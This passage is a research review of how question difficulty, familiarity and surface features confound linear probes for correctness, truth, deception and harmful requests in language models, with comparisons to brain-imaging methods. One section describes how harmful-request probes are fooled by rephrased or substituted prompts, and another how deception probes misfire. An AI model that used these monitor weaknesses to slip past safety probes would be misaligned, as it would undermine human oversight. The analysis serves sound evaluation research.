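Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. They used DeepMath, a set of hard problems with difficulty levels from 3 to 9 that they describe as human annotations. Linear probes on the last token of the problem predicted these levels in three models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.87. Lee and colleagues then controlled for the problem's topic, its length and the entropy of the model's first output token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

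| Model | Probe and difficulty | After the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Lee and colleagues stress that the correlation stays positive in all three models, but in Qwen it is very small. For Llama, entropy correlates with difficulty at only 0.18, so it can't explain the drop, and topic and length must account for most of it. The drop doesn't make the original signal spurious, because if problems in one branch of mathematics really are harder than those in another, controlling for topic removes part of the difficulty itself.

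Lee and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining, to MATH500, a set of 500 problems with its own five levels of difficulty. The correlations were lower, between 0.25 and 0.47. But the average correlation within a subject was about as high as the correlation across all seven subjects, which suggests that the probes do not depend on topic alone.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different measure. It defines a problem's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of tokens that one reference model, Qwen3.5-4B, generates for it. Probes on four models predicted this value from the problem alone, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.79 on 497 olympiad problems. Surface features explained about half of the variation in the probes' output.

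The claim that models "perceive" difficulty depends largely on whether their activations contain an estimate of difficulty or only a record of the topic. This distinction matters much less for the confound, because a correctness probe can use either signal, and in both cases it would be detecting a property of the question rather than the answer.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that difficulty for humans occupies a subspace of the activations that is shared across languages. But it used the same competition problems and leaves open whether the result extends to programming, common sense or open-ended writing. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) estimates how hard a question is for the model itself. The estimator performed well on datasets it had not been trained on, but much worse on other models. Researchers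 who want to control for how hard a question is for a model should therefore probably measure that difficulty in the same model.

### When difficulty goes with the label

With answer correctness, the correlation is built in. How strong it is depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, and one can calculate this. Suppose a probe detects the model's success rate on each question perfectly and detects nothing else. Take two questions with success rates s and s′, where s is higher. The probe always gives the first question the higher score. It ranks a pair of answers correctly when the first answer is right and the second wrong, which has probability s(1 − s′). It ranks them backwards in the opposite case, which has probability s′(1 − s). The difference between the two is s − s′. Averaging over all pairs of questions gives

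AUROC = ½ + E|s − s′| / (4m(1 − m)),

where E|s − s′| is the average gap between the success rates of two randomly drawn questions and m is the average success rate.

If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the probe's AUROC is 0.83. If they are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, it is 0.57. If the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, it is 1. A correctness probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the success rates were distributed.

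Removing one confound can introduce difficulty as another. To stop a correctness probe from relying on the training cutoff, Kazei added obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model also gets wrong, and tested the probe only on pre-cutoff questions. The probe could still succeed on these by distinguishing well-known facts from obscure ones. Kazei also compared the probe with a predictor that uses only features of the question, which would reveal part of this effect.

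Pairing a true statement with a false one about the same fact, or a right answer with a wrong one to the same question, removes the question's difficulty as a confound. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how models acquire knowledge during training, gives the model one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and trains a probe to tell them apart.

The correct and incorrect answers can still differ in other ways. *LUMOS* uses a wrong answer that the model itself produced, if there is one, and otherwise takes one from the remaining answer choices. If the model never gets a question wrong, a probe might therefore detect that the model would not have written the incorrect answer, instead of detecting the error.

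Deception datasets vary more. von Klinski and colleagues asked models each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant reliably answers correctly. Every question is easy for the model and appears with both labels, so difficulty can hardly be a confound. But in the original data, the system prompt, which sets up the character, perfectly predicts the label, so they also built a version in which both answers follow the same prompt.

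If the honest and deceptive examples come from different tasks, their difficulty may well differ, and either set could be harder. Style may be a bigger problem than difficulty. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, ran existing deception probes on honest text with features that often accompany deception. The probes often wrongly flagged this text as deceptive, for instance when it was harmless sarcasm or something the model was only reciting.

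For other concepts, each label can correspond to a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to identify whether Qwen3-14B was reasoning deductively, inductively or abductively (inferring the best explanation). Each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, and the probes were 100% accurate. When the researchers removed the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to chance.

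They conclude that the probes had detected only the format of the task. But because each type of reasoning had its own benchmark, removing the benchmark also removed the label, so the probes would have fallen to chance even if the activations did distinguish the types of reasoning. The experiment does show that these three benchmarks can't settle the question. The benchmarks presumably also differ in difficulty, which a probe could have used.

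The correlation with difficulty can even reverse between datasets. Ishraq and colleagues tried to predict whether a model that solves a problem will still succeed when someone rewords it or inserts a contradiction. On competition problems, easier problems were more robust, and the difficulty score had an AUROC of 0.88. On MATH, an older set, the same score had an AUROC of 0.35, so easier problems were more fragile. The samples are small (34 and 137 cases), but the confidence intervals don't overlap.

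The probable cause is how the test set was built. In the MATH data, one kind of rewording determined most of the labels, and 88% of the easiest problems had that rewording, compared with 45% of the hardest. A probe that had learned on the first set to treat easy problems as robust would have done worse than guessing on the second.

### Familiarity and successful recall

A question can be hard because it needs many steps or because the model has rarely encountered the fact it asks for. Unfamiliarity is easily confused with difficulty, but it correlates with different labels than difficulty does.

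One way to estimate how familiar a text is to a model is to measure the probability the model assigns to it. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) used this measure and found that, on average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false statements, statements about fiction, and statements about invented things. So even if a dataset balances true and false sentences for topic and difficulty, the true ones can still be more probable.

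Familiar text isn't always easy, though. Ishraq and colleagues found that all four of their models assigned higher probability to the text of harder problems, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.50. Perhaps the harder competition problems appear on more websites. Controlling for familiarity would therefore not control for difficulty, or vice versa.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for correctness mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question. A model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama may correctly say that he taught law in Chicago, but the same association may lead it to say, falsely, that he was born there. When asked about a person it doesn't know, the model has nothing to recall and produces a plausible city. The model can therefore be wrong whether or not it is recalling something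 about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues gave two models 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts from Wikidata, a public database. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

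They then trained separate classifiers to tell correct answers from each kind of error, always with equal numbers of both. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Correct answers and associated errors | Correct answers and unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
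| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The predictor in the last row uses only the number of people who view the subject's Wikipedia page each month, yet it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes. In the least popular of three groups of subjects, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors.

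An ordinary test would hide this weakness because about 84% of Llama's errors are unassociated. If a single probe matched both scores in the first row, its AUROC on the natural mix of errors would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or 0.89. The probe would still be poor at catching confident mistakes about well-known subjects, despite this high score.

Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to decline prompts of the kind that had led to unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new prompts of this kind, 28% of the prompts that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not separate the last two groups.

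Cheang and colleagues define associated errors as those that depend heavily on the subject's name, and unassociated errors as those that depend on it less. This somewhat sharpens the contrast. They acknowledge the problem for the attention results and point out that the other internal measures show the same pattern.

The sorting also makes the probe's 0.69 harder to interpret. Probability and popularity are at chance in that column, so the probe detects something they don't capture. This could be truth, but it could also be how strongly the model relies on the subject. The associated errors all exceed the average reliance of correct answers on the subject, while many correct answers must fall below it, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting reliance alone.

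Successful recall therefore differs from difficulty on any of the usual measures. A question about Obama's birthplace is easy for people and concerns a very popular subject, yet a model may get it wrong every time, so matching questions on human difficulty or popularity would not remove recall as a confound. Comparing a model's correct and incorrect attempts at the same question wouldn't test for it either if every attempt is wrong.

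### What corresponds to reaction time

In brain imaging, reaction time is a convenient measure of difficulty. A single pass through a transformer language model has no equivalent, but several measures can partly substitute for it.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, convert a model's activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token and find the layer from which the right answer is consistently more probable than a particular wrong one. When a model is asked for the capital of Illinois, for instance, Chicago might be more probable in the middle layers and Springfield only in later ones. In 20 models, including two for images, measures of this kind helped to predict people's accuracy and response times, even after accounting for the model's final probabilities.

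This suggests how something like processing time could affect a probe. A probe at a fixed middle layer might read easy questions after the model has settled on an answer and hard questions before it has. However, Hu and colleagues record the last layer when the model never favors the right answer, so their measure reflects errors as well as delay.

A few models have a kind of internal clock. In Mamba, a non-transformer design, each word advances the model's state by a timestep whose size depends on the input. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found that these timesteps predict how long people spend reading each word, after controlling for how predictable the word is.

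For models that reason in text before they answer, the obvious substitute is the length of the reasoning. A study by de Varda and colleagues at MIT found that reasoning models do the most processing on the kinds of problems that take people the longest (MIT News). According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in that study correlated with human response times at an average of 0.57 within tasks and 0.97 across tasks, though the second figure is based on only seven tasks.

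In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the models may simply have learned to write more for problems that look hard. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and found little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add one-digit numbers, although people are slower with two digits.

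Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two GPT-OSS models and more arithmetic problems. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind of problem, which also takes people longer. Reasoning length is therefore unlikely to be mere verbosity, but the result doesn't show whether the extra text helps the models solve the problems.

Reasoning length only has to correlate with difficulty to serve as a control for it, but it may capture difficulty for people rather than for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that people find hard, even when it can solve them reliably. Removing the effect of reasoning length could therefore leave much of the model's own difficulty in the data. Question length also needs attention. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), it correlated with human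 response times at 0.67, so the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models.

Reaction time also changes the fMRI signal itself. Answer length can't affect a probe that reads the activations before the model starts writing, so if the probe's output correlates with length, it is because both depend on the question. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the answer has a problem closer to the one in fMRI, because those activations may reflect how much text came before.

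Token probability is available even when the answer is a single word. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logical reasoning in which the gap in log-probability between a model's top two answers was larger on items that people answered faster. But token probability tracks difficulty better in some models than in others. In the three models Lee and colleagues studied, the entropy of the first token correlated with difficulty at 0.60, 0.39 and 0.18. Cheang and colleagues' results show that token probability also fails as a measure of difficulty when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

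### One model and a group of volunteers

A difficulty confound is easier to find in a single model than in Todd and colleagues' group of volunteers, because the researcher can check directly whether the positive items are harder for that model than the negative ones.

Testing several models is also not much like testing several volunteers. Ishraq and colleagues trained their four probes to predict the same reference model's reasoning length, and any two of them ranked the problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93. Some agreement is inevitable because the probes share a target. Still, if models tend to represent the same problems as hard, a difficulty confound will usually point the same way in all of them, and testing more models will reproduce it.

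The labels also differ. In the brain-imaging experiments, the researchers chose which rule a volunteer should follow on each trial, so any link between the rule and difficulty was accidental. Probes for statement truth are similar, because the researcher chooses the sentences. But probes for answer correctness use the model's own performance as the label, which the researcher can't assign in advance. The closest equivalent in brain imaging would be decoding whether a volunteer is about to make a mistake, and it would be unsurprising if that decoder responded to difficulty.

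Difficulty is much easier to measure in language models than in people. Researchers can ask a model the same question many times to measure how hard it is for that model, because each attempt can start with no memory of the others. A volunteer who saw the same problem fifty times would remember it, and reaction time indicates only indirectly how hard a trial was for a person.

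## Baselines that cannot see the model's own knowledge

A researcher can predict which questions a language model will get wrong without looking at its activations. The researcher trains a predictor on the model's record of right and wrong answers, gives it only the text of each new question, and compares its score with that of a probe that reads the activations. If this question-only baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model represents whether it knows the answer.

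If the probe and the baseline score equally well, that can't show that the model lacks a representation of its own knowledge, since two predictors can reach the same score in different ways. A higher score for the probe isn't conclusive either, because the activations of a large model may simply describe the question better than the baseline's input does. The probe's advantage is therefore stronger evidence when the baseline is good.

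### Predicting mistakes from the question

Seo and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer factual questions and marked each answer against a key. They recorded the model's activations at the position where the answer begins and trained a three-layer neural network on them to predict whether the answer would be right. They then ran the same questions through Sentence-BERT, an encoder that turns a sentence into a vector, and trained a network of the same design to predict from that vector whether LLaMA would be right. Sentence-BERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can't store many facts, but its vectors capture a question's topic and form.

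On ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts in 31 domains, the question-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 and the probe 0.89. The baseline does well because LLaMA answers nearly every prompt correctly in some domains and almost none in others. Part of this difference between domains comes from the answer key. One prompt asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the key accepts only physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many prompts about fields of work have this flaw, a predictor can improve its score by learning that answers to them usually count as wrong.

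Seo and colleagues doubt that complexity is a common shortcut, because questions within one dataset tend to be about equally complex. But if difficulty is measured by the model's own success rate, a domain in which the model nearly always fails is difficult even if none of the questions in it are complicated.

They then trained on some domains and tested on others. The baseline fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. For two other datasets, they removed question types whose answers are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions. The table gives AUROCs, with differences calculated before rounding. Explain is a dataset of requests for a longer description of a subject.

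| Dataset | Question only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, fewer question types | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

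(Two of these differences are not the ones Seo and colleagues print. They give the question-only score for HotpotQA as 0.70 in one place and 0.68 in another. The second figure is identical to their score for a different dataset, HaluEval, so it is probably a copying error, and it makes their difference 0.12. For Mintaka they print a difference of 0.09, but their own scores give 0.10.)

### What the subtraction assumes

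Seo and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of the model's self-awareness, by which they mean its use of information about itself rather than about the question:

A(own) ≈ A(activations) − A(question),

where A is the AUROC. This requires Sentence-BERT to capture all the useful information about the question that LLaMA's activations contain. It probably doesn't. Any property of the question that a large model represents and a small encoder misses, such as how obscure a name is, will count as self-awareness, and the difference will then be too large.

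The formula also requires Sentence-BERT's vector to be unrelated to LLaMA's knowledge. Violating this requirement can cause the opposite error. If LLaMA's knowledge includes a famous name and Sentence-BERT's vector also reflects that the name is famous, the subtraction attributes all the shared information to the question.

The last assumption, that AUROCs add up, is false. A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5, so two useless signals would add up to a perfect score. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC fixes that case, but adding still fails in general because a signal of a given strength adds less to a predictor that is already good.

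A standard model of two signals shows how much this can matter. Let z = Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that each signal follows a normal distribution among right answers and another with the same spread among wrong ones, and that the two signals are independent within each group. The best combination of them then satisfies

z(both)² = z(question)² + z(own)².

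On the original ParaRel data, z is 0.94 for the question and 1.21 for the activations. This puts the model's own signal at about 0.77, which alone would give an AUROC of 0.78. On the new domains, z is 0.19 for the question and 0.53 for the activations, which puts the model's own signal at about 0.50, or an AUROC of 0.69. By this calculation, the model's own signal is weaker on the new domains, even though the AUROC difference between probe and baseline is about twice as large (0.13 instead of 0.06).

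Seo and colleagues interpret the larger differences on the refined datasets to mean that probes use more information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. The calculation is only an illustration, since its assumptions may not hold, but it shows that AUROC differences alone can't support that interpretation. The result on Explain also doesn't fit it, because the difference there shrinks from 0.15 to 0.07. The evidence does support the more modest finding that on ParaRel most of the probe's success was available from the question alone.

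Their most telling result may come from a much simpler predictor, the average probability of LLaMA's most likely first tokens when it is told to answer in one word. This single number can contain very little information about a question's topic. On the original ParaRel data, its AUROC was 0.69, far below the probe's 0.89, but on the new domains it was 0.73, above the probe's 0.70. On Explain, the probe did better even in new domains.

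Kazei strengthened the question-only baseline by adding each question's category. The model answered 62.2%, 33.3% or 19.5% of questions correctly depending on the category, so the category is a coarse measure of how hard the questions are for the model. The activations raised accuracy over the strongest baseline by 2.4 percentage points on all questions and by 3.0 on questions from before the training cutoff, but lowered it by 2.5 on obscure questions. Scores varied by 3 to 6 points between folds of the data, so all three differences are within the noise.

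Kazei suggests a reason to expect this. A model itself decides whether to decline to answer, so its activations must encode that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and a model can produce answers without representing whether they are correct.

### Other language models as observers

Sentence-BERT may miss much of what a large model encodes about a question, so another large model would be a fairer baseline. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model in turn was the target, and the probes had to predict which questions it answered correctly. One linear probe, the self-probe, used the target's own activations at the end of the question. The others learned the same labels from another model's activations on the same question. The paper used three sets of factual questions and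 two of maths problems.

On the full test sets, the peers did about as well as the self-probe for all three targets on maths, and for two of the three on factual questions. The exception was Gemma, which had a small advantage in predicting itself, and Gemma's activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models.

This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because a peer, unlike Sentence-BERT, may itself have self-knowledge. Llama's activations might contain a signal about whether Llama knows the answer. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so that signal would also predict Qwen's success fairly well. A peer could therefore match the self-probe either because neither model has any information about its own success or because both do.

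Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They trained the probes on all the training questions and restricted only the test set. Retraining on the disagreements would have ruined the comparison, because on those questions the target is right exactly when the peer is wrong. A probe on the peer's activations could learn to detect when the peer will fail and then predict that the target will succeed. It might score very well without any information specific to the target.

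With this restriction, self-probes beat the peers in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset. In maths they had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues put the factual gap at about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is not 5 points of AUROC but the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

(self − peer) / (1 − peer).

When the larger Qwen-3-32B was added to the peers, the differences for the three original targets ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. For Gemma on the trivia set TriviaQA, the difference was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which implies that the best peer scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. These figures are averages across layers, including early ones where the self-probe has no advantage. At the best layer, the differences were between 0.03 and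 0.08. Still, the self-probe is barely better than guessing on the questions where self-knowledge would be most useful. Ashuach and colleagues expected low scores here because models tend to disagree about questions at the edge of what they know.

The test also puts the peers at a disadvantage. During training, a peer probe may have learned to rely on the peer's signal about its own success, because the two models usually succeed together. On the disagreements, that signal predicts the opposite of the target's result. Some of the gap could then come from the peer probe's reliance on this signal, even if the target's activations contain no special information about the target. This can't explain the whole result, though, because it requires the peer to have a signal about its own success. The gap appeared in both directions for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair must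 have such a signal, which means at least two of the three models do.

Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that any probe would do worse on the disagreements because they are harder questions. They reply that the peer probes' scores fell further than the self-probes' did. That is a fair answer, but a peer probe's score would also fall further if the probe were misled.

The contrast between facts and maths is easier to trust than the exact size of the gap, since the same test produced both results. It is also plausible, because two models trained on different text will have memorised different facts, and only a model's own activations can show whether it has retrieved a particular one. On the factual questions, the self-probe's advantage was close to zero in the first layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, which fits gradual retrieval. The difficulty of a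 maths problem depends more on the problem itself, so a probe on another model can detect it equally well. A maths probe that only matches probes on other models therefore provides no evidence of anything beyond the problem's difficulty.

In a separate experiment, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, inserted these into the sentence "This text discusses ...", and trained probes on the target's activations for that sentence. On the factual sets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. They kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic. On GSM1K, which consists of school word problems, they fell to chance, as one would expect from nouns like "savings account". Much of what a correctness probe detects on factual questions is therefore the model's response to the names in them, regardless of what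 the question asks. Some of that response could still be specific to the model, since models differ in which names they have learned well.

### Comparing activations with outputs

The model's own token probabilities are a different kind of baseline because they already reflect its knowledge. If they predict correctness as well as a probe does, the activations may well contain information about that knowledge, but there is no reason to conclude that they contain more of it than the token probabilities reflect.

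*Inside-Out* (2025) defines this kind of hidden knowledge by comparing two kinds of scoring function. External functions rate possible answers using only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal function captures more of that knowledge than every external function does, by a sufficient margin. *Inside-Out* reports an average relative gap of 40% in favour of the internal scores. Researchers cannot test every external function, so any such result holds only for the ones they tried.

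In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared activations with only one baseline, the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. They took 50 questions, each with one right answer and several wrong ones, averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, and scored new answers along the resulting direction. In five models, this method identified the right answer to science questions 10 to 32 percentage points more often than the probabilities did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the improvement was 38 to 52 points.

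Armstrong and colleagues used a weak baseline, though. It scored each answer separately by its average log-probability, without showing the model all the options together, as an ordinary multiple-choice test would. It also made no use of the 50 labelled questions. That matters especially for TruthfulQA, where they think their direction distinguishes cautious answers from overconfident ones. If so, a classifier trained only on the wording of the answers might do the same. And when they had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose among them, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, although a perfect choice would have reached 46.7%. They attribute this to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones they had used to find the direction.

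*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations improve a predictor that already has the outputs, but not always by much. In one task, the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. Adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. All four gains were statistically reliable. Yet a probe that used only the activations scored higher on the identifier task, where activations added least, than on the multiple-choice questions. For Qwen, a predictor that knew only which identifier was involved reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the identifier task.

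*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how a result changes when the baseline includes both the outputs and the question. It studies a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The activations raised the AUROC for correctness by 0.153 over the log-probabilities alone. But with six features of the question added, the baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the activations alone (0.683), and adding the activations to it gained only about 0.05. That result counted as unresolved under a plan fixed in advance, but as "mostly difficulty" under a simpler rule in the plan that allowed only two verdicts.

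The first combined predictor used 24,576 activations and a handful of surface features, and the surface features kept almost no weight (0.011%). It therefore scored the same as the activations alone, which made the comparison meaningless. The remedy was to compress the activations before adding the surface features.

The choice of baseline also matters for labels other than correctness. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe for whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.65 for a predictor using word frequencies and 0.60 for a classifier given the model's written reasoning. But a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output reached 0.73, and with 135 families of problems the difference from the probe was not statistically significant. A probe trained on correctness predicted sensitivity slightly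 better than the dedicated probe, with an AUROC of 0.77. The paper connects this with an overlap between sensitivity and difficulty. It also observes that probe studies commonly use only random directions or surface features for comparison, and this probe would have looked much better against those baselines alone.

Output-based baselines don't control for difficulty, because a model is usually less confident on questions it often gets wrong. If a probe and the output probabilities predict correctness equally well, both may mainly reflect how hard the question is for the model.

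### Why control tasks miss confounds

Many researchers check their probes with a control task, a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its high accuracy would be weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

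A probe that reads a confound passes this test easily. In the earlier example of 200 questions, a probe that detected only whether a question was easy or hard predicted correctness with 80% accuracy. If we instead give each question a random label, the probe's accuracy drops to about 50%, because the labels are unrelated to difficulty. Its selectivity is therefore 30 points, and it appears to have found real information about correctness.

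Randomising the labels breaks their connection with both the concept and the confound, so the control task can't show which one the probe was using. A question-only baseline can show this because it predicts the real labels from the question alone, without the model's activations.

### Probes for malicious requests

Companies and researchers also use probes to detect harmful requests before a model answers them, and a simple baseline does well on this task too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. It had no access to any language model, yet it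 was 84% to 100% accurate, and in most cases above 95%.

This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by vocabulary, but not that the probes rely on vocabulary. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" might become "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign and flagged the rest as malicious.

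When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned that malicious prompts in these datasets have a typical phrasing. They had also learned typical words. On a set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", they raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. (The substituted prompts are rather odd sentences, and a probe that has only seen two kinds of prompt has to put them somewhere, so the exact error rates may not carry over to natural text.)

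The models may still represent harmfulness. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them answered correctly between 96.5% and 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But they report these figures for the ordinary datasets, where counting words also works well, and not for the prompts with substituted content. Still, the models answered without being trained on those datasets, so they can't have picked up the datasets' peculiarities as the probes did.

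In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later tried to bring that understanding into the probe. They added an instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, and applied the probe at the end of the instruction. They always tested on a dataset not used for training. Averaged over datasets, the instruction raised the AUROC by up to about 0.04. On Llama and Gemma, it worked equally well when the classes were called "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement can't come from alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin still do not claim that their probe decodes actual harmfulness.

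## Removing difficulty statistically

A researcher can subtract the effect of difficulty from the activations and test whether a probe still works on what remains, rather than comparing the probe with a baseline. Brain-imaging researchers have long corrected for confounds this way and have found that the correction can make a decoder's score too low or too high.

### Confound regression

The usual correction is confound regression. It has four steps:

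1. Split the data into training and test items.
2. For each feature (a voxel or an activation), fit a linear regression on the training items that predicts the feature from the confound.
3. Use these regressions to predict every feature in both sets, and subtract the predictions.
4. Train the decoder on the corrected training items and test it on the corrected test items.

Let X contain the features, with one row per item, and let C contain the confound and a column of ones for the intercept. Then

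β̂ = (C_trainᵀ C_train)⁻¹ C_trainᵀ X_train

X_train,corrected = X_train − C_train β̂

X_test,corrected = X_test − C_test β̂.

If the confound has only two values, the regression subtracts each group's average. In the earlier example of 200 questions, it would subtract the average activations for easy questions from the activations for each easy question, and do the same for the hard ones. A probe that detected only the difficulty level would have nothing left to detect, so its AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.5.

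Adding difficulty as an input to the probe would not control for it. In an ordinary regression, adding the confound isolates the effects of the other variables, which researchers read from the individual coefficients. Decoding studies look at overall performance instead, and Snoek and colleagues point out that an extra predictor correlated with the target only raises that performance.

### Decoding sex without brain size

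Snoek and colleagues tested confound regression by decoding sex from MRI scans of brain structure in 122 women and 95 men. Men's brains are about 15% larger on average, so a decoder can succeed by detecting size. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 0.5 at chance here. Brain size alone predicted sex with a score of 0.78 or 0.81, depending on the tissue used to measure it. A decoder using the uncorrected scans scored about 0.85.

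The researchers first regressed brain size out of all 217 scans before splitting them into training and test sets. Performance fell sharply, and with the white-matter data it was significantly below chance however many voxels they used. When they instead estimated the regression on the training set alone, as in the steps above, the score was about 0.70. The scans therefore contain information about sex beyond overall size, but this information predicts sex less well than size alone does.

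The below-chance scores arise because regressing out the confound on the whole dataset makes every feature's correlation with it exactly zero, whereas even pure noise would correlate with it slightly by chance. In the extreme case where the confound is identical to the label, the correction gives each feature the same average in both classes, say zero. Suppose each class has ten items and we hold out one from each, with a value of +2 for class A and −1 for class B. The nine remaining A items must then average −0.22 and the nine remaining B items +0.11. The decoder learns that A items have lower values, so it gets both held-out items wrong.

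With many features, these small reversals add up. In one of Snoek and colleagues' simulations, where the features were pure noise and the confound was identical to the label, a decoder with 1,000 features got 0% right. The bias was smaller with fewer features or a weaker correlation between confound and label. Estimating the regression only on the training items removes the bias because the test items no longer influence what the researcher subtracts. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, also warn against correcting the training and test sets together. Probes usually use thousands of activations, so they need the same precaution.

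Todd and colleagues regressed reaction time out of the whole dataset and could then no longer decode the task rule. Woolgar and colleagues accounted for reaction time when estimating the activity patterns, and could still decode it. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the bias from whole-dataset regression may explain the difference. Regressing out reaction time fold by fold in Todd and colleagues' data could test this. If Snoek and colleagues are right, the best-known example of the confound is weaker evidence than it seemed, although the argument about signs that cancel across participants still holds.

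### Discarding items to balance the data

Researchers can also control for a confound by discarding items until it no longer correlates with the label. Using the same scans, Snoek and colleagues had to discard 46% of the participants in the grey-matter data and 40% in the white-matter data. The decoder often did as well as before, and sometimes better, even though it had fewer examples and could no longer benefit from brain size.

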